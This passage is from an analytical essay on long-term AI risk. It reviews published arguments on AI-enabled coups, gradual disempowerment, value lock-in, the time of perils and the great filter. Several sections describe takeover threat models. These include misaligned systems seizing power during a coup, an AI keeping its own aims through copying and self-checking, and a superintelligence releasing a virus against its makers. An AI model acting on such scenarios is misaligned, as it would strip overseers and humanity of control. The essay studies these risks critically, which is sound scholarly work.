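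The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters could hardly use people to control the AI during the coup. The attempt could therefore end in the loss of control that MIRI fears. Better alignment, in the sense of AI systems more reliably doing what their controllers want, would make them less likely to seize power for themselves but more useful to plotters, unless the systems refuse unlawful orders.

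### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control without a plot or a sudden leap in ability. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems have always needed people. About 60 percent of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Even brutal governments have had to keep enough of their people alive and working.

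If AI becomes the cheaper worker and the better decision-maker, firms and states depend less on people. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. As wages fall, people have less influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens, and it can use AI to shape their opinions in new ways. The state could protect people's incomes, but companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence it.

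Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's combined income starts out equal to the whole economy and grows by 3 percent a year while the economy grows by 30 percent. After twenty years people are about 80 percent richer, so someone looking only at living standards would miss that their share of the economy has fallen below 1 percent.

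In the absolute kind, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't afford to live. It places most of the possible remedies late on this path, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people may have little bargaining power by then, so the loss could be irreversible.

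The argument is weakest in moving from losing jobs to losing the power to object. People would enter the transition with votes, property and courts, and could use them to tax AI or take a share of its ownership. Countries that live off oil offer a partial test, because their governments also depend less on citizens' labour. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil income doesn't by itself end self-government. However, Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, courts and army. No society has yet managed without human labour, so there is no historical evidence on whether democratic institutions would survive that.

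### Harms that add up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The usual "decisive" hypothesis is that a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger can be modest because by then the failure of one system brings down others.

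The harms in her main scenario are mostly ones that AI already causes or could soon cause. They include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, people might have learned from forged messages to ignore official warnings, and most banks and power companies might depend on the same few AI systems. A cyberattack that an earlier society would have withstood could then cut off electricity, payments and food deliveries together, while the public disbelieves instructions on how to cope.

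The weakest part of this argument is the claim that recovery would be impossible. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people in a few years, yet kingdoms, universities and the Church survived, and the population recovered within about two centuries. A modern economy is more tightly connected and might fall further, but the collapse would not necessarily be permanent. Kasirzadeh says that critical thresholds exist but leaves setting them to other work, so her hypothesis can't yet be used to judge how much erosion is too much. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both her scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the damage worse but none that limits it. Accumulating harms seem most likely to become permanent by another route, for instance if a society that no longer trusts its institutions lets a strongman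 take over.

### Why an arrangement might last

Extinction is permanent even if nobody maintains it, and a collapse lasts for as long as the survivors can't rebuild. The other outcomes are permanent only if somebody or something stays in charge. Empires have tried and failed to stay in charge for thousands of years, so people who expect AI to make such lock-in possible have to explain why. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points in his argument. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his discussion of it hand-wavy and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

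Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the case in much more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They argue that if most of the world's economic and military power backed an AI-based institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They say this would be possible, but don't say it is likely.

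Their definition of lock-in is also weaker than the word suggests. A feature of society is locked in once great uncertainty about its long-run form has shrunk sharply. William MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this is useful because, if rulers will never change society, it makes little difference whether they could. So an outcome might never be undone even though somebody could, in principle, do so.

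MacAskill goes through the forces that have ended earlier regimes and asks which of them would remain:

| What has ended earlier regimes | What advanced AI could change |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds do not age, and medicine might stop human ageing too |
| Each generation has different values from the last | Those in power could choose the values of new AI systems, and perhaps of children |
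| Soldiers and officials disobey | Machines could enforce the rules without human cooperation |
| People lose, forget or reinterpret the founding rules | Exact copies would survive, and so would the original AI system that understood them |
| New inventions shift the balance of power | Few inventions would be left once society had found nearly everything there is to find |
| Foreign rivals invade or outcompete the regime | A world government would have no rivals, and very strong defences could protect several powers |

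MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It gives that system authority over the robots and AI systems that do the policing and fighting, and uses surveillance to stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It also stores copies of the system in several places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

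All of this depends on first giving an AI system exactly the goal of enforcing the constitution, and if MIRI is right, nobody knows how to do that. People can therefore lock in their values on purpose only if they have largely solved alignment. If they haven't, they lose control to AI, and a misaligned system that took power could use the same copying and checking to preserve its own aims.

### What could still break a lock-in

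Everything that people copy for long enough changes, from scriptures to genes. Digital storage is different because a machine can compare several copies and repair the odd one out. Suppose that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others, and that an institution keeps five copies of a system a trillion bits long, which it repairs once a year by majority vote. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The vote gets a bit wrong if at least three of its five copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

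10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

Across a trillion bits, that is one permanent error in about 100,000 years. With nine copies, at least five must flip together to cause a permanent error, and the average wait for one rises to about eight million billion years, far longer than the age of the universe.

The answer depends heavily on the errors being independent. A fault in the software that compares the copies, or an intruder who can reach all of them, would corrupt nine copies as easily as five. Exact copying also preserves any mistake in the original.

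The meaning of a constitution can drift even if its text is preserved perfectly. One written in 2030 would eventually have to cover things its drafters never imagined. Consulting the original AI system would partly help, but its knowledge would stop at 2030. Somebody would have to explain the new situation to it, and the explanation could sway the answer. Locking in broad aims is therefore more plausible than locking in detailed rules, and MacAskill's account allows for values that specify how they may change.

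A second objection is that rivalry between powers would continue to force change. A regime that clung to fixed values might lose out to one that adapted. But a capable AI system could keep changing its tactics while pursuing the same goal. MacAskill also doubts that several powers would stay evenly matched. If AI capability grows faster and faster, a country's small lead could soon become decisive.

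If no one wins outright, a lasting balance is still possible where territory is much easier to defend than to conquer. Rivals could also bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforce on both sides, if each could verify the goals of the other's systems, which no one can yet do. Several powers would then lock in different values, and each could permanently keep the share it held at the start.

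History gives little reason to expect defenders to keep a permanent advantage. Castles and trenches protected people until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks space settlement might be different, if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. He estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. The first groups to arrive could then hold what they had claimed. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether the most advanced weapons will favour attack or defence. If they favour attack, the rivalry could end in a single winner, who could lock in values without a balance of power.

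Physical shocks threaten an institution run by machines more early on than later. It needs electricity and spare parts, and only a handful of factories now make the most advanced chips. A nuclear war could destroy those factories while leaving many people alive and free of the regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that copies and industry could be spread so widely that no single disaster would reach them all. MacAskill adds that advanced AI could predict and manage almost any environmental risk. Both answers describe a mature regime, and a new one would have to survive long enough to build such protection.

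Supposedly permanent regimes have a poor record of lasting. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, Jupiter promises the Romans an empire without end. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, which lasted twelve years. MacAskill responds to this record by comparing history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but not that history will settle, which depends on whether AI really removes the causes of change listed in the table.

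Destroying a way of life can be easier than preserving one. MacAskill gives the example of the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III tried to eradicate Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. The campaign killed about 200,000 Cathars. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe for good, but Innocent's campaign did not keep western Europe Catholic.

A regime might become permanent in stages. MacAskill suggests that leaders who can hold power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage lasted twice as long as the one before and had a 10 percent chance of failure, the regime would have a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty stages, or about ten million years. It would still fall eventually, because the chance of failure would stay the same at every stage.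 But if that chance halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that each stage has to be much safer per year than the last. For real permanence, the risks have to shrink quickly enough that their sum stays finite. Past rulers mostly faced growing risks as they aged and their allies began to think about the succession. AI could plausibly reverse that trend, and MacAskill thinks people in power would probably try to use it that way, since people have so often tried to entrench their power. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. That is a personal judgement, and a reader who doubts the early stages has reason to put the figure lower.

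### Survival and a good outcome

People who survive the transition could still lose most of what makes survival worthwhile. If that loss were permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were still alive.

MacAskill separates the two issues by asking what would follow human extinction. He thinks it more likely than not that, if other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at about 50 percent. Taken together, these estimates leave roughly a one-in-four chance that it would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction matters about 75 percent less for the very long run than it first appears to. (The deaths of everyone alive would remain a reason to prevent it, whatever came later.)

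An AI takeover differs again, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Calling that a long-run disaster means judging that their civilisation would be worse than a human one. Someone willing to make that judgement has little reason to refuse to compare different human futures, and some of these look bad even though everyone in them is content. For example, a dictator who could design the next generation could create citizens who sincerely approved of the regime, and so would not need secret police.

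The same tools could do harm without a dictator. Views often change because older people die and younger ones think differently. A society that made its children and its AI systems share its moral views might be permanently stuck with its mistakes, and anyone looking for signs of oppression would find no protest.

Even some hopeful accounts leave people with little say over their future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found this attitude common in San Francisco, where people use "handover" to mean the deliberate version, in which humanity survives and entrusts its direction to AI. She cites the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and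 humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

Teslo objects that it's unclear how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough for a handover, what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Her evidence about attitudes to handover comes from three weeks of conversations in one city, but her objections would stand even if few people favoured it. She also accepts that the people who build AI are not especially good at predicting its effects on society.

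A defender of handover could answer that a fully aligned AI would respect people's wish to govern themselves and return decisions to them. If so, handover need not be a lock-in. Parliaments already delegate interest rates to central banks and can take the power back by changing the law. But people who had handed over everything would need enough knowledge, money and force of their own to overrule the AI, and gradual disempowerment would take these from them.

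## Would surviving the transition bring lasting safety?

Sagan imagined that civilisations which learn to limit their own power pass through a dangerous period and come out safe. Philosophers call the human version of this idea the *time of perils* hypothesis, under which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through. Much of the argument for putting existential risk ahead of other problems depends on this hypothesis. If humanity survived AI but faced equal danger in every later century, it would probably not last long, and saving it now would achieve much less than it seems to.

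David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, argues in *High risk, low reward* that the view that existential risk is high usually undermines the view that reducing it has astronomical value. Many people who worry about existential risk hold both views. Toby Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction. The belief that reducing the risk has astronomical value rests on how many people could live in the future.

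### What removing this century's risk is worth

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. (This r is unrelated to the returns to research effort, which are also written r.) Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

The chance of surviving this century is 1−r, the chance of surviving two is (1−r)², and so on. Adding up the value of each century, weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives the expected value of the future:

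V = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The gain follows in three steps.

1. Getting through this century is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything after it. That is v + v(1−r)/r, which simplifies to v/r.
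2. Cutting the risk from r to (1−f)r raises the chance of getting through by fr.
3. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

The value of a given fractional cut in risk does not depend on r. When r is high, the cut prevents more extinctions on average, but each one prevented saves a shorter future. Reducing the risk from 20 to 10 percent is therefore worth exactly as much as reducing it from 2 to 1 percent. If people can only cut risk by a fixed amount, the cut is worth less when the risk is higher, so pessimism weakens the case for making it. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2 percent, but 0.05v when it is 20 percent.

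In this model, reducing this century's risk alone can gain at most v. That is still a great deal, since v covers everything good that happens to everyone in a hundred years, and a cheap way of preventing extinction would be worth paying for on behalf of people already alive. The limit matters more for projects with a tiny chance of success. In Thorstad's example, an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth gains a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

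The time of perils hypothesis changes the first step. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent after this century, surviving it is worth v + 999v, or 1,000v. Removing a 20 percent risk this century then gains 0.2 × 1,000v = 200v, compared with v if the risk stays at 20 percent for ever.

A longer dangerous period soon destroys this advantage. If there are N perilous centuries, counting this one, and V_safe is the value of a future at the lower risk, then the gain is

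fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1) · V_safe

The first term never exceeds v, so any large gain has to come from the second. With ten perilous centuries, people who get through this one have a 13 percent chance of surviving the other nine, and the gain from removing this century's risk drops to about 28v. With fifty, their chance of surviving the rest is about one in 56,000, and the gain is back to about v. The table shows how the gain depends on how long the danger lasts and on the risk that follows it.

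| Centuries at 20 percent risk, counting this one | Later risk of 1 percent | Later risk of 0.1 percent | Later risk of 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 10 | 3.6v | 28v | 269v |
| 50 | about v | about v | about v |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, the person should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, almost nothing will save them, and they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

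### A more valuable future

One objection is that later centuries could be far better than this one, with more people and longer, happier lives. Thorstad tests several rates of growth while keeping the risk at 20 percent in every century. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing this century's risk gains 5v. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 45v. If it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction at a constant speed, the gain is 605v.

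The last figure is larger than the 200v from a short time of perils, so growth can make a big difference even if risk doesn't fall. But the settlers would have to set out almost immediately. At 20 percent risk per century, humanity has only about a 1 percent chance of lasting twenty centuries, so growth that starts later adds very little. Growth also makes reducing risk worth more when the risk is lower. If value rises as the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v if the risk is 20 percent and nearly 50,000v if it is 0.2 percent.

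Another objection is that good institutions could also reduce risk in later centuries. Thorstad finds that cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century would gain only about 0.56v, where v is the value of one century. Cutting it by nine-tenths would gain 45v, but would still leave a 2 percent risk each century, so humanity would last only about fifty centuries on average.

People who think the present danger is high need a reason to expect a steep and lasting fall soon. In their view, technology raised the risk, and future technology will be more powerful. Unless something else changes, their own argument suggests that risk will stay high or rise.

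### Settling space

Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring to stay alive. A single catastrophe can destroy a species that lives on one planet, but it would take several to destroy a species spread over many planets.

Thorstad agrees that settling other planets would almost eliminate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the total risk at one in six, so removing the natural risk would barely change the total. Much of the danger in such estimates comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

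The objection is stronger for AI than for pandemics. People on Mars would hear about an outbreak on Earth, and a pathogen could reach them only by surviving months in a sealed ship. If five settlements each faced an independent 20 percent risk of being lost per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be about one in 3,000. But an intelligent enemy could attack all five at once, so the risks would not be independent.

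Distances between stars would give better protection. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if nothing travels faster than light, people in one star system could have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another. Thorstad replies that humanity will not spread that widely for many millennia, which is far too late to make the dangerous period short. An intelligence explosion might bring settlement forward by compressing centuries of engineering into decades, but humanity would then have to survive the arrival of advanced AI before it gained this protection.

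### Wisdom and wealth

Sagan and Ord both describe the problem as humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. If they are right, risk could fall as humanity matures. Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individuals change little.

Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why this should happen soon or how it would cut risk so steeply. On unity, he argues that if a country with at least 5 percent of the world's population, such as China or India, joined a world government, its leaders would have to consider the safety of at most twenty times as many people as before. He thinks this falls well short of what is needed. As for patience, voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

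The twentyfold limit applies to how much leaders care about the risk, not to the risk itself, so it proves less than it seems to. An enforced treaty could remove a particular danger entirely without anyone caring twenty times as much. But Thorstad's complaint about missing details is still valid, because nobody has shown which institutions would reduce a 20 percent risk to 0.1 percent or how they would keep it there.

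Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument helps explain how risk could eventually fall. As a society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. The society should therefore shift workers and research from consumer goods to safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under suitable conditions, if a society allocates its resources optimally, risk rises for a time, perhaps centuries, then falls towards zero quickly enough to give the society a real chance of lasting billions of years.

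Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two doubts about it. First, the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology rather than consumption, and safety in the model also depends on technology. Even research meant to protect people can create risks. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Second, he doubts that societies will allocate resources optimally, because each country would rather let the others pay for global safety.

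The second doubt seems more serious, because competition between AI developers is an example of it. One argument against the first is that the supply of dangerous inventions may be limited. If society eventually discovered nearly everything there is to find, new technology would stop creating new risks. But humanity would first have to survive all the inventions along the way, and the model does not estimate how long that would take.

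### Protection by aligned superintelligence

The strongest reason to expect a short time of perils is AI. A superintelligence with the right aims could watch for engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. It could start within decades and continue for as long as it lasted. Thorstad leaves this argument aside in *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), a forum version of the same work, he limits his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. His case therefore leaves out the argument that matters most for the singularity.

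*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, also challenges the assumption that every danger recurs. People face the danger of nuclear war every year that the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence would be more like a danger people face once. If superintelligence is impossible, or if people survive its arrival, much of the risk may be over. Treating it as a 20 percent risk that returns every century would greatly exaggerate the chance that it eventually kills everyone.

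This is a good objection to assuming constant risk, but getting past one danger doesn't remove the others. If half of a 20 percent risk comes from AI and disappears after this century, about 10 percent remains. Getting through this century would then be worth 10v, and removing all of this century's risk would gain only 2v. To get from there to 200v, an aligned AI would also have to suppress the remaining dangers permanently.

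Such an AI would need most of the powers that make lock-in possible, so any mistakes in its values could last as long as its protection. In Thorstad's model, only extinction counts as a catastrophe, so a permanent tyranny that kept everyone alive would be classed as safe.

### How much credence is enough?

Someone can doubt all of this and still think it should guide decisions. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. In the 2022 working paper, Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, but a hypothesis that is probably false can still dominate an expected value calculation.

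This reply's success depends on which version of the hypothesis is given a 1 percent probability. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that risk falls to 0.1 percent per century after this one, and a 99 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent per century forever. Removing this century's risk then gains 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × v, or about 3v, which is not astronomical. In a more extreme version, risk falls to one in ten million per century, which gives humanity a fair chance of lasting a billion years. If that version is true, the gain is 2 million v, so a 1 percent credence in it makes the average gain about 20,000v.

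In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, Thorstad answers that nobody should assume the 1 percent probability without an argument. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as his example of a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would not object to giving that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He divides the strong version of the time of perils into four claims: risk is very high this century, it falls within a few centuries, it falls by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and it stays low without exception for a million or a billion years. He sees no reason to assume that the probability of all four being true is near 1 percent, or even near one in 100,000.

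Thorstad also warns against repeatedly replying that a small credence is enough. A 1 percent credence in the time of perils makes the expected gain a hundred times smaller. If the argument also depends on a vast future population and a disputed moral theory, each held with 1 percent credence, the gain shrinks a millionfold.

Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, and had never claimed that any scenario with high stakes deserves a probability of 1 percent. He finds a time of perils far more credible than endless carols. He also objects that Thorstad's paper called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, as if that were enough to dismiss it. Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, but the probability still needs support, as Thorstad says.

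AI provides some of that support, because it links the four claims. A single event, the arrival of an aligned superintelligence able to protect people, could make risk fall soon, steeply and for good. Multiplying four small probabilities as if they were independent would then give far too low an answer. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. This is only a personal judgement, but it doesn't seem too high if superintelligence is likely this century. Someone who doubts that it is should choose a lower figure.

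Uncertainty about the level of risk doesn't help in the same way. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent per century for ever. Removing this century's risk gains only v in either case, even though the future is worth about 500v on average. The gain is larger only if risk is high now and falls later within the same possible future.

### The silent sky

If civilisations often reached lasting safety, some should have had time to spread across the galaxy, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. This is called the Fermi paradox. One proposed solution is a "great filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all life from developing into a civilisation that others could detect. The filter might lie in our past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or still be ahead of us.

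A technology can be the filter only if almost every advanced civilisation discovers it and the discovery almost always ends in disaster. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which takes these conditions from Nick Bostrom, shows how a small annual risk could be enough. If a million people were able to destroy civilisation with biotechnology, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, a civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years.

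In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI is the filter. He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilisation develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups might let AI escalate a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers were a nuisance and release a deadly virus. He therefore estimates that a civilisation able to communicate by radio lasts only 100 to 200 years.

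Garrett puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy, N, by multiplying the rate at which they appear by how long they last. Stars form at a known rate, and together with the share that have suitable planets this gives a factor of about 0.1 per year. For the chance that such a planet produces life, then intelligence, then technology, he uses another 0.1. The result is

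N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

or one to two civilisations at any time. In an article for The Conversation he gives a lifetime of less than 100 years, counting from the start of interstellar radio in 1960 to his estimate of superintelligence in 2040. That would make N less than one. Either number fits the silence, since radio searches cover too little of the sky to find one or two short-lived civilisations.

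The calculation is not evidence for the filter, however, because Garrett derives the short lifetime from his view of AI rather than from astronomical observations. The second 0.1 is also an optimistic guess, and he notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the true figure were one in a million, the galaxy would contain an average of only 0.1 communicating civilisations even if each lasted a million years, which would explain the silence without AI.

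A harder problem for Garrett's proposal is that a superintelligence could outlive its makers. It might collect energy, build machines and send probes to other stars, and astronomers might see the results. Garrett says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel. His filter therefore works only if the AI is destroyed too, which might happen if a nuclear war came before it could maintain itself.

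That would have to happen almost every time. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation per century, or 50 million over the past five billion years if the rate was steady. If only one in a million had left behind an AI that spread, there would have been 50 such AIs. The silence is therefore some evidence against the idea that civilisations are common and usually fall to superintelligences that expand without limit. It doesn't show that such an AI is unlikely on Earth, because human civilisation may be one of very few.

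An expanding AI might also be hard to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers civilisations that survive and hand their space industry to AI. He expects them to send out small, slow probes instead of enclosing stars in solar collectors. At 1 percent of the speed of light, a probe could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. A ten-kilogram probe at that speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which is little for an advanced industry.

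Ivliev still treats the lack of alien probes near the Earth as evidence that no old civilisation of this kind arose within reach. That evidence is weak, because nobody can currently rule out a ten-kilogram object drifting among the asteroids. His argument also concerns AI that preserves life and knowledge for its makers, and an AI that had killed its makers might have less reason to be discreet. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because humans might never have evolved to look for an expanding AI if one had reached the solar system long ago.

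Garrett recommends strict international regulation of AI and faster progress towards settling other planets, so that people elsewhere could survive a disaster on one planet and learn from it. These recommendations do not depend on the astronomy. Thorstad's doubts about the Martian colonists also apply to Garrett's case for settlement, and Garrett himself thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before any self-sustaining colony. The remaining option is regulation, which Garrett thinks will be very difficult and may be impossible.

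## Do decisions made now matter more than later ones?

In 2011 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. He had called these centuries the most important in history as early as 1984, but in his books he asserted the claim without arguing for it. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, made the claim precise enough to test and concluded that it is probably false.

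In his version, the *hinge of history* hypothesis is that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He measures the influence of a time by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. Investing includes recruiting people with the same aims as well as putting money in a fund. Influence depends on knowledge as well as on what is at stake. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time and still had little influence.

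MacAskill chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should give now or later. Money that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. A donor who cares about the next billion years loses little by waiting two centuries, so she needs a special reason to give today, such as the present being unusually influential.

### MacAskill's two arguments

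His first argument is about base rates. He says that before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as random members of the whole population, past and future. A random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the hundred funniest people there. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could be yet to live, and a random person's chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are yet to live, the chance is one in a hundred million.

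Evidence can make a very unlikely hypothesis plausible, but raising its probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about three, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments about superintelligence are informal and concern events that have not happened.

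MacAskill also finds the hypothesis "fishy". Someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it, and someone who seems to live at the hinge of history should likewise suspect a mistake in the reasoning. People exaggerate the importance of what they can see. His example is Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The example is awkward for his argument, because Qin did unite China and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, for about two thousand years.

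The second argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose from piles of straw. He knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, could have done nothing about them, and held moral views that most people now reject. MacAskill would rather such a person had passed his money on to us than spent it on improving the distant future. He thinks the same holds, less clearly, for someone in 1970, before scientists had developed the idea of nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries should be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

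### How the starting odds decide the matter

If civilisation lasts a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, this century's chance is one in a million.

Now suppose instead that some event will one day fix the future for good, such as extinction or lock-in. In each century it has a 1 percent chance of happening, provided that it has not happened already. Counting this century as the first, the chance that it happens in century n is

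P(n) = 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

That is a chance of one in 100 for this century, about one in 270 for the hundredth and about one in 2.3 million for the thousandth. The chance is smaller for later centuries because the event can happen in them only if every earlier century left the future open. The table shows how the same evidence affects someone starting from each position.

| How much likelier the evidence is if this is the decisive century | Starting from one in a million | Starting from one in 100 |
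|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 percent |
| 10 times | 1 in 100,000 | 9 percent |
| 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | 50 percent |

A person who is unsure which of the two priors is right ends up much closer to the higher one. Giving the higher prior only a 10 percent chance of being right makes the starting odds about one in 1,000.

The 1 percent is only an illustration. Toby Ord tried to derive a figure from history in a comment on an earlier version of the essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, and a rule that goes back to Laplace puts the chance for the next century at about one in 2,000. Ord slightly prefers a variant that halves this. Counting lives instead of centuries raises the chance to 5 percent, or 2.5 percent on the variant, because about a twentieth of everyone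 who has ever lived is alive now.

MacAskill replied that the answer changes if the count starts with the first mammals or with the Industrial Revolution. He added that the same rule would have given the first human a 50 percent chance of being the strongest who ever lived. If she knew that only three people would ever live, their chances would add up to three-quarters, although one of them has to be the strongest. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later, while an extinction prevents later ones. The chances of such an event also don't have to add up to one, since it might never happen.

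The choice of starting point is a weakness, and Ord's remedy is to estimate how long it would take for the event to have an even chance of happening. That requires a judgement about technology and institutions, which the base-rate argument was supposed to make unnecessary. MacAskill also pointed out that he and Ord were estimating different things, since the future might become fixed this century without anyone now being able to affect how.

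### Two replies

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's version no longer expresses what Parfit meant. Parfit called the period decisive because humanity's survival was in doubt, but MacAskill's version assumes that an immense number of people will follow us. Anyone who knew that version to be true would know that humanity survives, and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

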